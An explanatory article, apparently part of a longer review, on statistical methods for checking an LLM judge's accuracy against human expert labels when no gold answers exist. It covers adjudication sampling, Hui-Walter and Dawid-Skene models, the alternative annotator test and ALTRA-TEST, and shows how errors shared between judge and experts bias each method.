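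The results were different for a simple share. In the hardest scenario, the two-step method had a typical error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for correcting toward the people's unreviewed majority labels. The people's mistakes largely canceled, so accepting them added less error than relying on about 500 adjudicated labels. But the unreviewed labels gave misleading confidence intervals, while the two-step method's 95% intervals contained the true share 94% of the time.

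### Which items to adjudicate

The researchers recommend adjudicating more of the items on which the two people disagree, because the human labels are least reliable there. In the realistic scenario, an item was 11 times as likely to go to an adjudicator if the people disagreed about it. But agreed items also need some chance of adjudication. If people agree on a wrong label and such items can never be selected for review, the first prediction will have no adjudicated examples of them to draw on, and the correction will leave the error in place. The formula also divides by ρ, so it is undefined for an item with no chance of adjudication.

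The researchers mean agreement between two people, but the same reasoning applies to agreement between a judge and an expert. An evaluator could review every dispute and a random quarter of the agreed items, then count each sampled agreed item four times. Reviewing a much smaller fraction of the agreed items would save work but make the estimate unstable. In the hardest simulation, some items had about a 2% chance of adjudication, so each one that an expert adjudicated had to count as about 45 items.

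The method assumes that the adjudicated labels are right. The researchers tested it with adjudicators who err on 5% of items, with errors related to the variable under study. The estimated slope was about 0.13 below the true value of 1, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. The method converges on the adjudicators' average, just as ordinary correction converges on the experts', so it helps only if the adjudicators are more accurate than the first annotators.

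### Two tests and two populations

Without better labels, an evaluator can assume that the judge and the experts make their errors independently, given the truth. Among correct answers, the judge is then equally likely to err whether or not the experts do, and the same holds among wrong answers. With one judge and one expert, there are still five unknowns and only three independent numbers to estimate them from, so the evaluator also needs more data.

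In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough to estimate the error rates of both if researchers apply them to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three independent numbers, making six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: the rate of disease in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

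To apply this to a judge, suppose the judge and the experts also grade a second model, which answers 50% of questions correctly. If the experts never erred, the judge's specificity would be 67% on the first model's answers and 86% on the second's. If the judge never erred, the experts' specificity would be 76% on the first and 86% on the second. Both explanations contradict the assumption that error rates stay the same. That leaves the true explanation and its mirror image, in which the judge and the experts are both usually wrong.

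Shared errors bias the method's estimates. If the judge and the experts err together on 4% of each model's answers, the method estimates that the first model is right 77.4% of the time instead of 80%. It also estimates the experts' accuracy at 93.7% and the judge's at 99.2%, when the true values are 90% and 95%. The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it counts most of the shared errors as correct labels. This bias can't be detected from the data, because the wrong estimates reproduce all six numbers exactly.

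The judge's error rates may also differ between the two models, as Fiedler's results for Mistral Large suggest. If they do, Hui and Walter's method will give wrong results even when the errors are independent.

### Several raters

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model for any number of raters that treats the correct label as unknown and gives each rater their own error rates. The calculation starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to estimate how likely each possible label is for each item, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Three raters are enough for yes-or-no items. Their labels can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies for estimating seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share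 of items whose correct label is yes.

An evaluator could therefore add a second expert to the anchor and estimate the accuracy of both experts and the judge without an umpire. But two experts may well share a mistaken opinion, and their agreement will then count as evidence that they are right. The table shows the estimated accuracies when the two experts are actually 90% accurate each and the judge is 95% accurate. It assumes that half of the answers are correct and that the judge errs independently of the experts.

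| Items both experts get wrong | Experts' estimated accuracy | Judge's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 90% | 95% |
| 3% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 86% |

If the experts share half of their mistakes, the model wrongly ranks them above the judge. It can just as easily make the opposite error. If two judges were trained on similar text and one expert is better than both, the judges' shared mistakes would make the expert look worse.

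With four or more raters, there are more numbers than unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal that some raters share errors. But a mistake that all of them share can't be detected this way, because their labels look the same as if they were all right.

In the Wikipedia study in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, the measured bias of the other workers' labels depended heavily on how the reference panel's ratings were combined. Combining them with Dawid and Skene's model gave a slope of −1.42, a majority vote gave −1.50, and the proportion of raters who saw an attack gave −1.10. The other workers' labels were seriously biased when measured against the first two slopes but almost unbiased against the third.

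### When the experts' error rates are known

If a previous study has measured how often the experts err, the evaluator can use those error rates to correct the share of answers they accept. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* applies the usual sensitivity and specificity formula to the experts instead of the judge. In its main example, the experts accept 74% of the answers, including 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of answers that are correct is then (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 80%. The calculation doesn't use the judge's labels, so it doesn't matter whether the judge and the experts share errors.

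To find the judge's own error rates, however, the researchers have to assume independence. Of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 77. Let x be the number of correct answers among these and y the number of wrong ones. The experts also accept 68.5 of the 77 and reject the other 8.5, so

68.5 = 0.9x + 0.1y

8.5 = 0.1x + 0.9y

The paper writes these two equations in matrix form and inverts the matrix, which gives x = 76 and y = 1. Since 80 of the 100 answers are correct and 20 are wrong, the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and rejects 95% of the wrong ones.

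If the judge and the experts are both wrong on 4% of the answers, the two numbers on the left become 72 and 5, and the solution is x = 80.4 and y = −3.4. A negative number of answers is impossible, so the evaluator can see that something is wrong. A smaller overlap in their errors is harder to notice. If they are both wrong on 1% of the answers instead of the 0.5% expected by chance, the equations give a specificity of 98% for the judge, which is too high but plausible.

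Measuring the experts' error rates also requires answers already known to be correct or wrong. Suppose a careful review has tested the experts on 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. With 200 further expert labels, the corrected share has a standard error of 5.8 points, and an unlimited number of expert labels would only reduce that to 4.4. The researchers derive these corrections mathematically but do not test them on data.

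### Comparing the judge with one annotator at a time

An evaluator may only need to know whether the judge can replace an annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items. For each annotator in turn, the test checks, item by item, whether that person or the judge agrees with more of the other annotators. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators by a statistical test.

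Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test allows the judge to do somewhat worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, which means the share of items on which the judge does worse than the person can exceed the share on which it does better by up to 20 percentage points. This is generous for yes-or-no questions. If three experts are each 90% accurate and err independently, a judge that is 70% accurate would pass with enough items.

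A pass with that allowance therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than the experts. Without the allowance, the test can identify a better judge if the experts' errors are independent, because a more accurate judge will agree with the other experts more often than the expert it is compared with does. But the difference is small, so by a rough calculation, a 95% accurate judge would need about 440 items to have an 80% chance of beating a single one of these experts.

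The test can't show that a judge is better than the group. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets a perfect score if it always gives the annotators' majority label, so being right when the majority is wrong can only lower a judge's score. Treating the majority as correct is reasonable when the experts' errors are independent. The majority of three experts who are each 90% accurate is then right 97.2% of the time, compared with 95% for the judge. In the main example, the majority would accept 78.3% of the answers, closer to the true 80% than the judge's 77%. But if the experts share a mistaken opinion, the majority will share it too, and a judge that copies the mistake will score higher than one that avoids it.

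Something like this may have happened with SummEval, a dataset of summaries scored by experts. The experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral, one of the weaker models in the study, gave similarly generous scores and was the only model to pass the alternative annotator test for consistency without examples in its prompt. The test would also have penalized GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for flagging made-up statements that all three experts had missed. Calderon and colleagues recognize the problem of lopsided scores and suggest giving more weight to items with rarer labels. This would make it harder to pass by always giving the top score, but it would not correct labels that all the experts got wrong.

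To test whether a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing both with known correct answers and removing the allowance. In their example, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the people's average of 60 but outscores only one of them.

### Putting the judge on the panel

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the items, which many datasets don't provide. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label. It measures how well the labels agree before and after the replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, it adds no more than 10% to the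 disagreement. For example, if the people's agreement is 0.60, agreement after the replacement has to be above 0.56 with 95% confidence.

In simulations with 200 items, the test passed 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. The researchers also tried the test on photographs from CIFAR-10H, where they could check the labels against those of the original dataset. The average person matched the original labels 94% of the time. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that did at least as well, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

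The test can pass a judge that raises agreement, which matters for a judge that is better than the people. A stricter version also requires the judge to be indistinguishable from a person. With the same 10% margin, the stricter version passed only 3% of the more accurate judges, because they made the labels too consistent.

On 20 real datasets, models passed the test in 71 of 201 cases and raised the agreement in 49 of those. A judge can raise agreement by being more accurate than the annotators or by learning the mistakes they share. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors the judge shares with the annotators.

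Omar and colleagues also simulated annotators in a larger and a smaller group, each with its own view of the correct labels. When the larger group dominated, a judge that followed the smaller group's view rarely passed, even if it applied that view more consistently than the annotators did. They meant the groups to represent different perspectives, but the result would be the same if the smaller group were right.
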